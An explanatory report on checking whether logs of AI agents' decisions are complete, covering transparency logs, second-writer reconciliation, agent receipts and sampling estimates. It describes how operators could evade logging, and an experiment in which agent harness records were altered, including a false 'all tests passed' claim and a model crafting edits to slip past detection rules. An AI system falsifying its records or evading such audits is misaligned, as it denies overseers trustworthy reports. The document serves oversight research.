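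Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) now requires the authorities that Chrome trusts to submit every website precertificate to at least one log before they issue the certificate. The rule took effect on 15 June 2026. DigiCert, a large authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging two weeks earlier, according to its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*. The rule covers even certificates that no browser will ever check, but Google can punish a violation only if it finds an unlogged certificate, so an auditor must still look for missing entries for those certificates.

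Logging also does not stop a false certificate from working. Someone has to notice it, and according to the 2023 survey, the services that monitor the logs cannot guarantee that they retrieve every entry.

### Logins and decryption that need a log entry

Certificate Transparency depended on browser makers changing their software. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes Larch, a login system that needs no changes from websites and is designed to show users which accounts a thief has entered.

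Larch divides each login secret between the user's device and a separate log service. For example, if the secret is 42 and arithmetic wraps around at 101, the log service might hold 77 and the device 66, since 66 + 77 = 143 and 143 - 101 = 42. Neither number alone reveals anything about the secret. To log in, the device and the log service run a procedure that uses both parts and gives the device a valid login only if the log service obtains an encrypted record of the website's name, which the user can read but the log service cannot.

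This takes 74 to 150 milliseconds per login, excluding advance preparation for one-time codes. The login method determines how much the log is certain to contain.

| Login method | What a thief with the user's device cannot keep out of the log |
|---|---|
| Security key or passkey | Every login that uses the original key |
| One-time code from an app | Every code generated, although some websites accept the same code repeatedly for about a minute |
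| Password | The first login to each website, after which the thief knows the password |

After logging in once, a thief can often add a new key or password to the account and then log in without the log service. Dauterman and colleagues argue that a user recovering from a theft mostly wants to know whether the thief entered an account at all, which the record of the first login shows. But an auditor counting decisions also needs a record of every later action.

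A firm could split its contract-signing key in the same way, with an outside log service holding one part. But Larch assumes that the user is honest when setting up the account and that the thief arrives later. A dishonest firm might keep a second, undivided key from the start. Customers would have to refuse contracts signed with any key the log service had not helped create, so the method would again depend on the relying party.

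*Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) applies a similar idea to reading encrypted data. One use would be to let the authorities decrypt citizens' emails during investigations while leaving evidence of how often they do it. The decryption key stays inside a hardware device, which also stores the root of a public log. To decrypt an email, an official enters the request in the log and gives the device an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the version of the log whose root it stores. The device checks both proofs, decrypts the email and stores the new root. If the official later deleted the request, the next consistency proof would fail and the device would stop decrypting.

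The official could still show the device one log and the public another. Ryan therefore has the device sign its stored root together with a value nobody could have known in advance, such as the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. Citizens can check that this recent root matches the log they see. If they cannot obtain a signed root, they should assume the arrangement has broken down.

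The delay is small. A working system described in *Accountable Decryption made Formal* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) took about 5.5 milliseconds to decrypt with 300,000 entries in the log. Trusting the device is a harder problem, and Ryan suggests that an international group of companies might make it jointly. Dividing the key among several officials is not an adequate substitute, because the officials can decrypt together without anyone detecting it, as Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) point out. The log also records only the decryption, so an official who has a readable email can copy it or act on it without a further entry.

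### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Some AI features on Apple's phones and computers send requests to servers, which have to read the user's data to respond. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the user's device decides which servers to trust. Apple publishes a hash of every release of the server software in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the device obtains an attestation of the software each server is running, and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. Apple could install an unlogged release on a server, but that server couldn't read users' requests.

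The devices check automatically and belong to the users, who have little reason to collude. But Apple writes both the checking software and the server software, and an update could remove the check. Researchers can at least examine devices they own. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs and found that it uses the published protocol.

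They also found differences between Apple's documents and what its servers did. A token meant for a single request worked between two and five times, and the servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. Outsiders cannot rebuild the source code to confirm it matches the programs Apple ships. Apple may also wait up to 90 days after logging a release before publishing the software, so devices can rely on a release that outsiders cannot yet inspect.

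A complete log of releases also provides little information about how each release treats the data. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of the service for processing photographs and logged two versions of its software. Both passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for 27 photographs. But one version secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from each photograph, enough for an almost perfect reconstruction of the small image it had processed. The experiment did not use Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps such data.

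In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's servers. Apple keeps a second append-only log of the Google hardware involved, and only Apple approves the software. Using Google as a host therefore does not give users an independent check on which releases Apple approves.

### Unregistered charges and treaties

Legislators have used the same method without cryptography. When a British company borrows money, it may give the lender a *charge*, a claim on its property if it fails to repay. If nobody delivers the charge for registration in time, section 859H of the Companies Act 2006 makes it void against other creditors, an administrator, and a liquidator, who sells a failed company's property to pay its debts (Judiciary NI, 2026). The company must then repay the money immediately, but the lender loses its priority over unsecured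 creditors.

This rule works well when a company fails, because the other creditors receive more money if a charge is void. Checking for unregistered charges is also a routine part of handling an insolvency. The Insolvency Service's *Avoidance of Charges* (2010) lists failure to register as one of two grounds for setting a charge aside. But if the company repays its loan and stays in business, perhaps nobody will ever check whether the charge was registered.

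The penalty also falls on honest lenders. TLT's *Late registration of charges after liquidation* describes a lender whose first application to register a charge failed. Its solicitors sent a corrected form, received no confirmation and assumed it had been accepted. The lender discovered more than a year later that the second application had also failed. By then the borrower was in liquidation, and the court refused to allow late registration. Courts can allow it when the failure was accidental, but in the case that Wedlake Bell's *HNW Lending Ltd v Registrar of Companies for Northern Ireland* discusses, the court considered the liquidation more important than the length of the delay. AI operators would make similar mistakes, so a rule that voids unlogged actions needs quick confirmation that an action has been logged and a way to correct errors.

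Registration has been much less effective for treaties. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN and prevents a party from invoking an unregistered treaty before any UN body. *Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations* calls this a "milder sanction" than the League of Nations' earlier rule that a treaty was not binding until registered. UN bodies have not generally asked for proof of registration, and the International Court of Justice has given effect to some unregistered agreements.

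Even strict enforcement might not reveal many secret treaties. Two states that both want to honor a secret agreement can carry it out without asking a UN body to enforce it. Similarly, a firm and a customer who are both happy with an unlogged contract can perform it without going to court.

A law that voids unlogged contracts also has to specify which party can no longer enforce them. If neither party could, the firm could escape any unlogged contract it regretted by pointing to the gap in its own log. It would be better to let only the customer enforce an unlogged contract. The firm would then have a strong reason to log its contracts, although the customer might check the log only when it wanted to get out of one.

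### Payments, hiring, software and models

For each kind of AI decision, an auditor can ask who the relying party is, whether it would check for a log entry, and whether it might help the operator avoid the check.

Payments suit the method well because the relying party is a bank, which already checks automatically whether each instruction is authorised and could also require proof of a log entry. The proof would have to name the payee and the amount and be valid for only one payment. Otherwise, the firm could log one approved payment of $100 and reuse its proof for 50 others. A bank would have good reason to require this proof if a regulator made it liable for unlogged payments, and it would risk its licence by colluding with the firm. It would be easier for the firm to evade the check by opening an account at another bank that doesn't require proof.

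Hiring is more difficult because only some of the decisions need someone else's acceptance to take effect. A payroll provider could refuse to add a new employee without a logged decision. It might be reluctant to annoy its client, but a legal duty could make it refuse. But a firm can reject an applicant by never replying, which leaves the applicant with nothing to refuse, even though they would gladly check the log and have no reason to collude. The law could treat an application as open until the firm logs a decision, and let the applicant demand a logged decision after 60 days. This would reveal unlogged rejections if applicants used the right.

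Whether a check can block unlogged software releases depends on who owns the machines that run them. Customers' devices can refuse unlogged releases automatically, much as Apple's devices refuse to send data to servers running unlogged software, and few customers would want to help a supplier install an unapproved release. When an operator deploys software on its own servers, an engineer who can change the software can probably also turn off the check. An outside cloud provider could check releases instead, although it would have a commercial reason to be lenient with a large client.

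If an AI laboratory sells access to a new model through another company's cloud platform, that platform could also be a relying party. It could refuse to host any version without a logged approval, and a regulator would have only a few large platforms to supervise. But a laboratory that owns its platform would be checking itself. If a laboratory publishes the model for anyone to download, the check has to happen before publication, because people who want the model have no reason to refuse a version without a logged approval and can pass copies to others.

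A laboratory could also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and keep the key in a device like Ryan's. Loading the model would then require a log entry even inside the laboratory. As with attested machines, though, this would not reveal a copy someone had made earlier.

In all these cases, the share of off-log decisions that recipients stop can be very different from the share of recipients that check. Suppose 90% of the firm's customers refuse unlogged contracts. If the sales team sent its 500 unlogged contracts to customers at random, about 50 would take effect. But if the team knows which customers don't check, it can send all 500 to them, and all 500 could take effect.

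### Decisions with no outside recipient

Advice takes effect as soon as someone follows it. When a reviewer follows a private chatbot's recommendation, the customer still receives valid proof of a logged approval and cannot refuse the advice behind it. The proof also doesn't show whether the reviewer exercised any judgement, which is a limit of every decision log.

Internal strategy has a similar problem. If a laboratory's managers decide to drop a safety test, nobody outside has to accept that decision. Some strategies later require an outsider's help. For example, if the managers order more computer chips, the supplier could ask for a logged approval of the order. But the log could then contain a valid entry for the purchase without recording the reason for it.

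The method is also weak when the operator owns the recipient, such as a subsidiary, a data centre or another AI agent. The two laboratories with an agreement about approving training changes have this problem, because each laboratory's own computers carry out the changes. Each laboratory could give an outside log service part of a key that its computers need before they accept a change, but it could still train another model on computers that don't need the key.

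## Comparing the log with records kept by others

Even when nobody can block an unlogged action, an auditor may find a trace of it in someone else's records. A *second writer* is a party outside the operator's control, such as the bank that makes the firm's payments, that keeps its own record of the same events. The auditor can use that record for a *reconciliation*, matching the two records in both directions to find entries missing from either.

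### Matching in both directions

Suppose the firm's agents issue refunds, and one day's records are as follows.

| Firm's log | Bank's record |
|---|---|
| $40 to Ana | $40 to Ana |
| $60 to Ben | $40 to Ana |
| $40 to Carl | $60 to Ben |

Both records have three lines and a total of $140, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. If the auditor looks for a payment to match each log entry, there is none for Carl, so either the firm invented that refund or the payment failed. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor has to start from the bank's record instead and look for a log entry to match each payment. This search finds only one entry for two payments to Ana.

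The second search works only if the auditor matches each entry to no more than one payment. If both payments could match the same entry, Ana's extra $40 would go unnoticed. The two records also need enough details in common. An entry that read "refund issued" could match any of the three payments. Zhao therefore asks for two things when an operator claims to log every external action: the details that determine each action's effect, such as the recipient, and an identifier that appears in both records. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields, which include the action requested but not these details.

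In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) turns two-way matching into a formal test for software that runs AI agents. The tester takes snapshots of a set of files before the agents start and after they finish. Let D be the changes between the snapshots, and S the log's entries for actions that the software approved and carried out. Each item in D or S consists of an operation and a target, such as "delete, report.txt", and repeated items count separately. The log passes if D = S, meaning that the changes and entries match one to one.

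A log that passes does not have any of these faults:

- An agent changed a file without approval. D would contain an extra item.
- The log has an entry for a change that never happened. S would contain an extra item.
- An approved action failed, but the log has it as a success. S would again contain an extra item.
- The software approved a change to one file, and the agent changed another. D and S would each contain an item that the other lacked.

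Metere planted each of these faults in simulated runs with different numbers of files, agents and rounds of work. Across 27,000 runs, including 5,400 without a fault, the test found every fault and raised no false alarms. Each planted fault makes D and S differ by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the software compares them correctly.

The test does not detect an agent that has permission to add one line to a file and adds a different one, since the operation and target still match. It also misses an agent that reads a file and leaks the contents, because reading changes nothing. The operator's own software may produce D as well as S, in which case a dishonest operator could leave the same change out of both and they would still be equal. For an auditor to use the test as evidence against such an operator, someone else has to record the changes.

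### The fourth email

In Zhao's teaching case, the mail gateway recorded four emails. The agent's signed log contains only three of them, and the authorisation server has no permission that matches the fourth. There are three possible explanations, only one of which is that the agent sent the email without permission and kept it out of the log.

| What happened | Is the agent's log incomplete? | Did the agent break the policy? |
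|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the email by a route that its log does not cover | Yes | Yes |
| The agent sent the email as usual, but its log lost the entry | Yes | Yes |
| A person sent the email from the same account | No | No |

The answers in the last column depend on the server's record being complete for the relevant period. The log's coverage is 75% under the first two explanations and 100% under the third. The auditor cannot tell which explanation is correct, because the gateway identifies only the shared account.

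Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each email, which would resolve the case. The firm could also give the agent its own account, as long as nobody else had the password. Either change has to be in place before the email is sent. An operator that wants reconciliation to work should therefore try it on a few days' records early on, while there is still time to add any missing detail.

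Other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server, so their records are not fully independent of the agent's team. The records are good evidence for an auditor who suspects that team, but weaker evidence for a regulator who suspects the firm's management, because management can give orders to all three teams. The regulator would also need a record kept by someone outside the firm.

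### An experiment with a second writer

Dai and colleagues tested how well outside records reveal omissions and made-up entries in the records of AI agents. These agents run inside a *harness*, software that passes messages between the language model and its tools and usually writes the record of the run. They first examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had append-only logs, but the harness wrote them. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the source code behind each one. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the other partial credit.

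The researchers then tested whether a careful reader could detect alterations without a second record. They changed each of 115 records once, by carefully removing, rewriting or inventing a passage. Three language models and a panel of 20 people each had to say whether a record had been altered, without seeing the original.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
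| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged more of the altered records than the other two models did, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered ones. In 74% to 91% of runs, all three models worked out from the records which software fault the agent had been fixing. A record can therefore be useful for understanding what an agent did even when its reader cannot tell whether it is accurate.

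The models had particular trouble noticing omissions made by the harness itself. In 14 runs, the researchers had a harness leave one of the model's replies out of its record. When they asked Claude directly whether each record was faithful, it rejected 7 of these 14 records and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. In another 14 runs, the harness added a false statement that all the tests had passed. Claude rejected all of those records and DeepSeek rejected 11. The false statement gave the models something to doubt, but a record with a missing reply looked much like an honest one.

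Unlike the harness's own hash chain, a second record, called a ledger, exposed all 28 of these false records. The researchers placed the ledger outside the harness, at two points that the harness could not avoid. One part copied everything that passed between the harness and the model. The other recorded which programs ran on the machine and which files changed. Simple software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or a rewrite.

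The comparison needs exemptions because a harness legitimately records some text that never passes to or from the model. For example, it records the output of the last command in a run but doesn't send it to the model, which has already finished. The two main tests differed in when the researchers settled these exemptions.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five record formats, with some exemptions added after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 of 115 with only the exemptions named beforehand) |
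| Three harnesses running another company's model, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The figure of 37 false alarms is a better guide than the figure of 1 to what an auditor would see when first comparing an unfamiliar log with a second record. Of these, 27 came from a single harness, and most had the same harmless cause, the output of the last command. After the researchers learned the formats and fixed the rules, new records produced no false alarms. They later applied the same rules to two more harnesses and found 52 of 56 alterations, again without flagging any of the 56 unaltered records.

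A rule that exempted almost everything would also raise no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from unrelated tasks. The software flagged all 199. However, exemptions can hide alterations. One of the two alterations missed in the second test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the output of a run's last command, which the rules exempted.

The ledger also revealed unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a popular harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects them and requests a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the second test, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because they came in groups and 14 because they contained a setting it did not support. The other two are unexplained. Since SWE-agent rejected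 most of the missing calls, they probably had no effect, but an auditor who wanted to know what the agent had attempted would have missed them.

Someone who knows the rules can look for gaps in them. The researchers gave a language model the rules and the ledger and had it add one false passage to each of 100 records. The software caught all 65 passages with new text. It missed all 35 that repeated something genuine from the same record, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the words, not how many times. An auditor who matched both of Ana's refunds to a single entry would make the same mistake. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers changed the rule so that each ledger item could usually match only one passage. The new rule caught all of the next 50, but in one format it flagged two of 21 unaltered records, while the original rule had flagged none.

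A second writer can also accurately record false information that it was given. In one experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed test had passed and wrote the same thing in its own record. The copy of the model's messages contained the false report too, so the two records matched. But the other part of the ledger had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, and this code indicated failure. It revealed the false report in all 11 runs that contained one. An auditor should therefore look for at least one second writer that can observe an action's effects, instead of relying only on those that receive the operator's description of it.

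In these experiments, the operator ran both the ledger and the harness, so a dishonest operator could have rewritten both. The model provider kept its own copies of the calls, which the operator could not change. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the second test's 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. When they added the two other harnesses, which request replies in a different way, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those copies also matched, but an auditor could not treat a call's absence from the provider's records as evidence that it never happened.

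The setting was much simpler than that of a working firm. Five harnesses carried out 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, under one honest operator. In the second test, the researchers also confined each harness to a network whose only exit led through the ledger. The results are strong evidence that two-way matching finds omissions among events that a second writer records, but they do not show how often a firm's staff would send an agent's work through a private account that no ledger covers.

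### Mutual records and receipts

In the bank example, the second record exists because the bank needs it for its own business. Two parties can also agree to record each other's messages. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, traces this idea to PeerReview, which Haeberlen and colleagues built in 2007 for networks whose machines belong to different owners. If the firm's machine sends a contract to a customer's machine, the following happens:

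1. The firm's machine logs the contract as sent. It attaches a signed statement of the latest hash in its log.
2. The customer's machine checks the statement and discards the contract if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, it logs the contract as received and replies with a signed statement of its own latest hash.
3. If the reply does not arrive, the firm's machine complains to the customer's *witnesses*, other machines with the job of checking that one. They treat the customer's machine as suspect until it replies.

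Each side now has signed proof that the other logged the contract. If the firm later removes the contract from its log, the hashes no longer match the signed statement the customer holds. To detect whether the firm keeps one log for this customer and another for everybody else, machines pass the signed statements to the witnesses, which check that they all fit a single log. This works if the firm's machine or at least one of its witnesses follows the rules.

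The resulting log is complete only for messages exchanged with machines that follow the rules, since a colluding customer's machine could accept contracts without signed statements. The checking also limits the size of the network. If PeerReview has to detect every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines, so it can handle only a few hundred machines. It can handle many more if their owners accept a small chance of missing a fault.

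PeerReview's witnesses also replay each log through a reference copy of the software to check whether the machine behaved correctly. This requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. *AUDITA* notes that a later system, CSAR, dealt with randomness by also logging the random choices. The exchange of signed statements matters more for completeness than the replay does, and it works for any kind of software. But according to *AUDITA*, one current draft format for agents' audit records still has a single writer and no receipts.

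*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services agents use should issue signed receipts. An agent calling a service presents a token that proves its authority. The service carries out or refuses the request and signs a receipt that records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public append-only log. The owner finds the receipts by searching that log for the agent's token.

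Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and the signed receipt was less than half a kilobyte, so processing time and storage are not the main obstacles. A bigger problem is that services have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A regulator or a large customer could give them a reason by requiring receipts.

A set of valid receipts can still be incomplete. If the public log holds 20 receipts for an agent and the log's operator returns only ten, all ten pass every check. Figuera suggests having the operator sign a statement that the results are exhaustive, downloading the whole log, or publishing each receipt in several logs and searching all of them. The auditor also needs to know every token the agent has. If the sales team obtains a second token for the agent and nobody tells the auditor, a search for the first token won't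 return the receipts for the second.

Figuera's design protects an agent's owner from whoever runs the agent. In the example, the firm both owns and runs the agent, and it holds the key that decrypts the receipts. A regulator would have to rely on the firm to hand over the receipts unless the services also encrypted a copy for the regulator.

### Comparing possible second writers

How much a second record is worth depends partly on who could have influenced it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 in several respects, and an audit's overall grade is its lowest. For control, an auditor from another team in the same organisation gets a 1, and a separate firm paid by the audited organisation gets a 2. A 3 requires an auditor with enforceable access that a third party appoints and pays. For evidence, a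 log that a provider controls gets a 1, because the provider can alter it even though the agent cannot. Signing each record and registering it with outside witnesses makes later alterations detectable and raises the grade to 2.

The grades are for auditors and their evidence, but similar questions apply to second writers.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who pays it, and why it might collude |
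|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its models and their replies | Decisions by people or by other companies' models | The operator pays for each call, and the provider may want to keep a large customer |
| Bank | The amount, time and recipient of each payment | Decisions that move no money, and accounts at other banks | The operator pays fees, but the bank would risk its licence |
| Cloud host | The machines, storage and network traffic that the operator uses | Work on other machines, and often the content of encrypted data | The operator pays, sometimes enough to have a lot of influence |
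| Affected people | The contract, refusal or payment they received | Anything that did not reach them | Nobody pays them, but those who benefit may keep quiet |

A model provider's records would be very useful for checking the log of a firm whose agents all use that provider's models. They are not an independent check when an AI laboratory runs its own model, because the laboratory is both provider and operator. The same is true of records from a cloud host that the operator owns.

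A bank's records can reveal unlogged decisions even if the bank didn't know about them. Suppose that 380 of the 500 customers with unlogged contracts pay the firm by the end of the year. The auditor compares the bank's record of incoming payments with the firm's logged contracts and finds 380 payments from customers who have no contract in the log. Some might be for contracts from earlier years, so the auditor has to check them, but the auditor now has a list of customers to ask. The bank's record doesn't help the auditor find the 120 contracts that customers haven't yet paid for.

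The people affected by a firm's decisions are hard to bribe when there are many of them, and together they see every decision that reaches someone outside the firm. But most do not know that a log exists. The firm could be required to give each customer a receipt with the number of the log entry, so that they can look it up. The receipt should also contain a hash of the contract and the customer's details, because otherwise the firm could give the same number to two customers with identical contracts, and both would find an entry that seemed to be theirs. Customers who wanted an unlogged contract would not complain about a missing receipt, so receipts work best for decisions that people dislike, such as rejecting a job application.

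The auditor should obtain the second record directly from whoever keeps it. If the bank's record reaches the auditor through the firm, the firm can remove lines from it. The auditor also has to check whether the second record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that stored hashes of web pages. For 74 addresses, the service had read exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read, so it may have captured only the beginning of each page. Signing those hashes would not have revealed the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record show whether the observation finished, what population it covers and what it leaves out.

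Zhao recommends guidance on logging under which operators would name a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely reconcile the log with that writer's record. Naming the writer in advance prevents an operator from choosing whichever outside record matches the log. To limit the harm to privacy, the second writer would keep only the details needed for the check, and only for a limited time. For a payment, those could be the amount, the recipient and an identifier, but not the conversation that led to it.

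### Decisions that touch no second writer

Additional second writers help only with decisions that at least one of them can see. Ghanem and Al-Bander have a formula for faults that escape several auditors with a shared weakness, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose that a share *g* of off-log decisions touches no second writer, and that every second writer could see the rest but misses each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The share that escapes *k* second writers is then:

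share missed = g + (1 − g)q^k

If *g* is 10% and *q* is 20%, one second writer misses 28% of the off-log decisions, three together miss about 10.7%, and a hundred would still miss 10%. The operator can also increase *g* if it knows that the auditor will use records from its bank and model provider, by moving the decisions it wants to hide to another bank and a model on its own machines.

Some decisions leave no trace in anyone else's records, even when nobody is trying to hide them. If a manager at an AI laboratory tells an engineer in person to skip a safety test, no money moves and no customer receives anything. The log and every outside record are the same as if the manager had said nothing, so by the argument about two histories, comparing them cannot reveal the decision.

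The two laboratories with an agreement about approving training changes are in much the same position. Each could give the other signed copies of its log, and they could reconcile their records of any messages they exchange. But a laboratory can make an unapproved change on its own computers, with its own model, without sending anyone a message, so none of the second writers in the table would have a record to compare with its log.

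## Estimating how many decisions are missing

Matching a whole log against someone else's record is easy when both are digital and share an identifier. When each check means finding a paper contract or telephoning a customer, matching everything takes a lot of work, so an auditor can instead check a random sample and estimate how many decisions the log lacks, provided the sample comes from outside the log.

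The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for auditors of US public companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives examples of suitable sources. Auditors looking for purchases missing from a company's accounts might sample its later payments, and auditors looking for missing sales might sample shipping documents.

### Sampling effects and tracing them to the log

An auditor of the firm's contracts could work as follows:

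1. The firm seals its log by giving the auditor the final hash. Otherwise, it could add entries after learning which contracts the auditor had picked.
2. The auditor obtains a list of effects directly from an outside party, such as payments from the firm's bank, and numbers them.
3. The auditor draws numbers at random from the whole list, so that every effect has the same chance of selection.
4. The auditor looks for a separate log entry for each effect drawn, and counts the effects without one.

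If the auditor could list all 12,500 customers who received a contract, a random sample of 100 of them would have a 98% chance of including at least one of the 500 whose contracts were not logged.

If D of N decisions are missing from the log and the auditor samples n, the chance of finding at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − D/N)^n

If D of N decisions are missing from the log, each draw has a 1 − D/N chance of picking a logged decision, so the chance that n draws find no missing decision is (1 − D/N)ⁿ. Auditors use the term *discovery sampling* for sampling that aims to find at least one example of a problem.

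The formula also gives an upper limit on the omission rate when the auditor finds no omissions. Setting (1 − D/N)^n equal to 5% and solving for D/N gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators also use this rule. When no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is three divided by the number of patients, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

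If the auditor samples 300 effects and finds all of them in the log, the omission rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the rate were 1% or higher, the auditor would find all 300 in the log no more than 5% of the time. But 1% of 100,000 decisions is 1,000, and if only a handful are missing, a sample of 300 is very unlikely to include any of them.

| Decisions missing from 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
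|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 100 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 20 | 6% | about 14,000 |
| 5 | 1.5% | about 45,000 |

The last column uses a slightly different formula, because the first one allows the auditor to draw the same decision twice. That makes little difference with a sample of 300, but it would raise the last figure to about 59,900. For an auditor who never repeats a draw, a manual for nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA (1982), gives a good approximation:

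n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here β is the acceptable chance of missing every omission. If the auditor checks 45% of the decisions, they have a 55% chance of missing each of the five hidden ones and a 0.55^5, or about 5%, chance of missing all five.

A small sample is enough if the auditor can tolerate a fairly high omission rate. For example, the PCAOB treats a sample of 60 items with no faults as acceptable evidence that the fault rate is no more than 5%. That might be adequate for small refunds, but it would be a poor standard for changes to the training of a laboratory's strongest model, because five omissions there could matter more than 1,000 missing refunds.

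If the auditor finds omissions, the rate in the sample is the best estimate of the rate in the whole list. If 3 of 300 sampled decisions are missing from the log, the estimate is about 1,000 omissions in 100,000 decisions, although the true number could easily be 2,500. These figures apply only to the list that the auditor sampled, so finding no omissions in a sample of bank payments gives no upper bound on the number of unlogged decisions that moved no money.

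### Capture–recapture

Sometimes the auditor has no list of all the effects, only some decisions that came to light in other ways, such as through complaints. The auditor can still estimate the total number of decisions using *capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals. If a biologist tags 100 fish in a lake and a fifth of a later catch have tags, the lake probably has about 500 fish.

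Suppose a log contains 900 decisions. The auditor independently finds 200 decisions, of which 160 are in the log. The estimate is:

total = (900 × 200) / 160 = 1,125

The log contains 160 of the 200 decisions that the auditor found, so its estimated coverage is 80%. At that coverage, 225 decisions are missing from the log. The auditor found 40 of them, and the other 185 are on neither list.

This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the auditor is as likely to find a decision that is in the log as one that isn't. This would be true if the auditor drew the 200 at random from all the decisions, but it may not be if they came from complaints and tips. For example, if customers complain mainly when they cannot find their contract in the log, the lists will overlap too little and the estimated total will be too high.

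An estimate that is too low is the more worrying error. Suppose staff made another 300 decisions by private message, and these had no chance of appearing on either list. The true total would be 1,425 and the log's coverage would be 63%, but the three numbers in the formula would not change, so the estimate would still be 1,125.

The estimate can also be too low when every decision has some chance of appearing on both lists. Suppose the same 900 and 200 decisions came from two offices.

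| Office | In the log | Found by the auditor | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 760 | 160 | 152 | 800 |
| Regional office | 140 | 40 | 8 | 700 |
| Sum | 900 | 200 | 160 | 1,500 |

Head office's decisions are more likely than the regional office's to be in the log and to come to the auditor's attention. Estimating each office separately gives a total of 1,500 decisions, of which the log covers only 60%. Pooling the offices gives 1,125, because head office supplies nearly all the overlap. An auditor should therefore group decisions by anything that might affect whether people record them. But groups can be too small for a reliable estimate. If the auditor had found six matches in the regional office instead of eight, that office's estimated total would have been 933.

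### A test on an official record

*Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to a US Bureau of Justice Statistics program that was meant to count every death during an arrest. The assessment compared the program's list of people killed by police with the FBI's list for 2003 to 2009 and 2011.

| | On the FBI's list | Not on the FBI's list |
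|---|---|---|
| **On the program's list** | 1,681 | 1,939 |
| **Not on the program's list** | 1,704 | 2,103 (estimated) |

The program had recorded 3,620 of an estimated 7,427 killings, or 49%. Banks and colleagues treated this as the highest plausible coverage, partly because they assumed that every police agency responsible for a killing appeared on at least one of the two lists. When they adjusted for agencies that might be on neither, their estimate fell to 36%. By 2011, the program's coverage had improved to between 59% and 69%.

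They also had to match the lists without names, using details such as the police agency, the year, and the person's sex and age. Matching errors change the estimate. If the auditor in the earlier example missed ten of the 160 matches, the estimated total would rise from 1,125 to 1,200.

Lum and Ball (2015) argued in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that the estimate of 7,427 was too low. In 26 states, the program relied solely on the media to identify killings, and a death that attracts reporters may also be more likely to reach the FBI's list. The original analysis had grouped deaths by race and age to reduce this dependence between the lists, but Lum and Ball calculated that grouping raised the estimate of deaths on neither list only from 1,966 to 2,103.

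They then used data on killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had three or more lists and could estimate how strongly each pair was related. Applying those relationships to the US lists raised the estimated total to about 10,000. The program's coverage would then be about 36%, and nearly half of the killings would be on neither list. These estimates assume that the US lists are related in much the same way as the foreign ones, which nobody has verified.

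A third list helps, but the estimate still depends on an assumption. Suppose an auditor has the log, a file of complaints and a set of leaked emails. Among the decisions in the emails, the auditor can measure how strongly being in the log is related to being in the complaints. The usual method assumes that this relationship is equally strong among decisions that are not in the emails. The auditor cannot check this, because some of those decisions are on none of the lists. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, still relies on an assumption of this kind.

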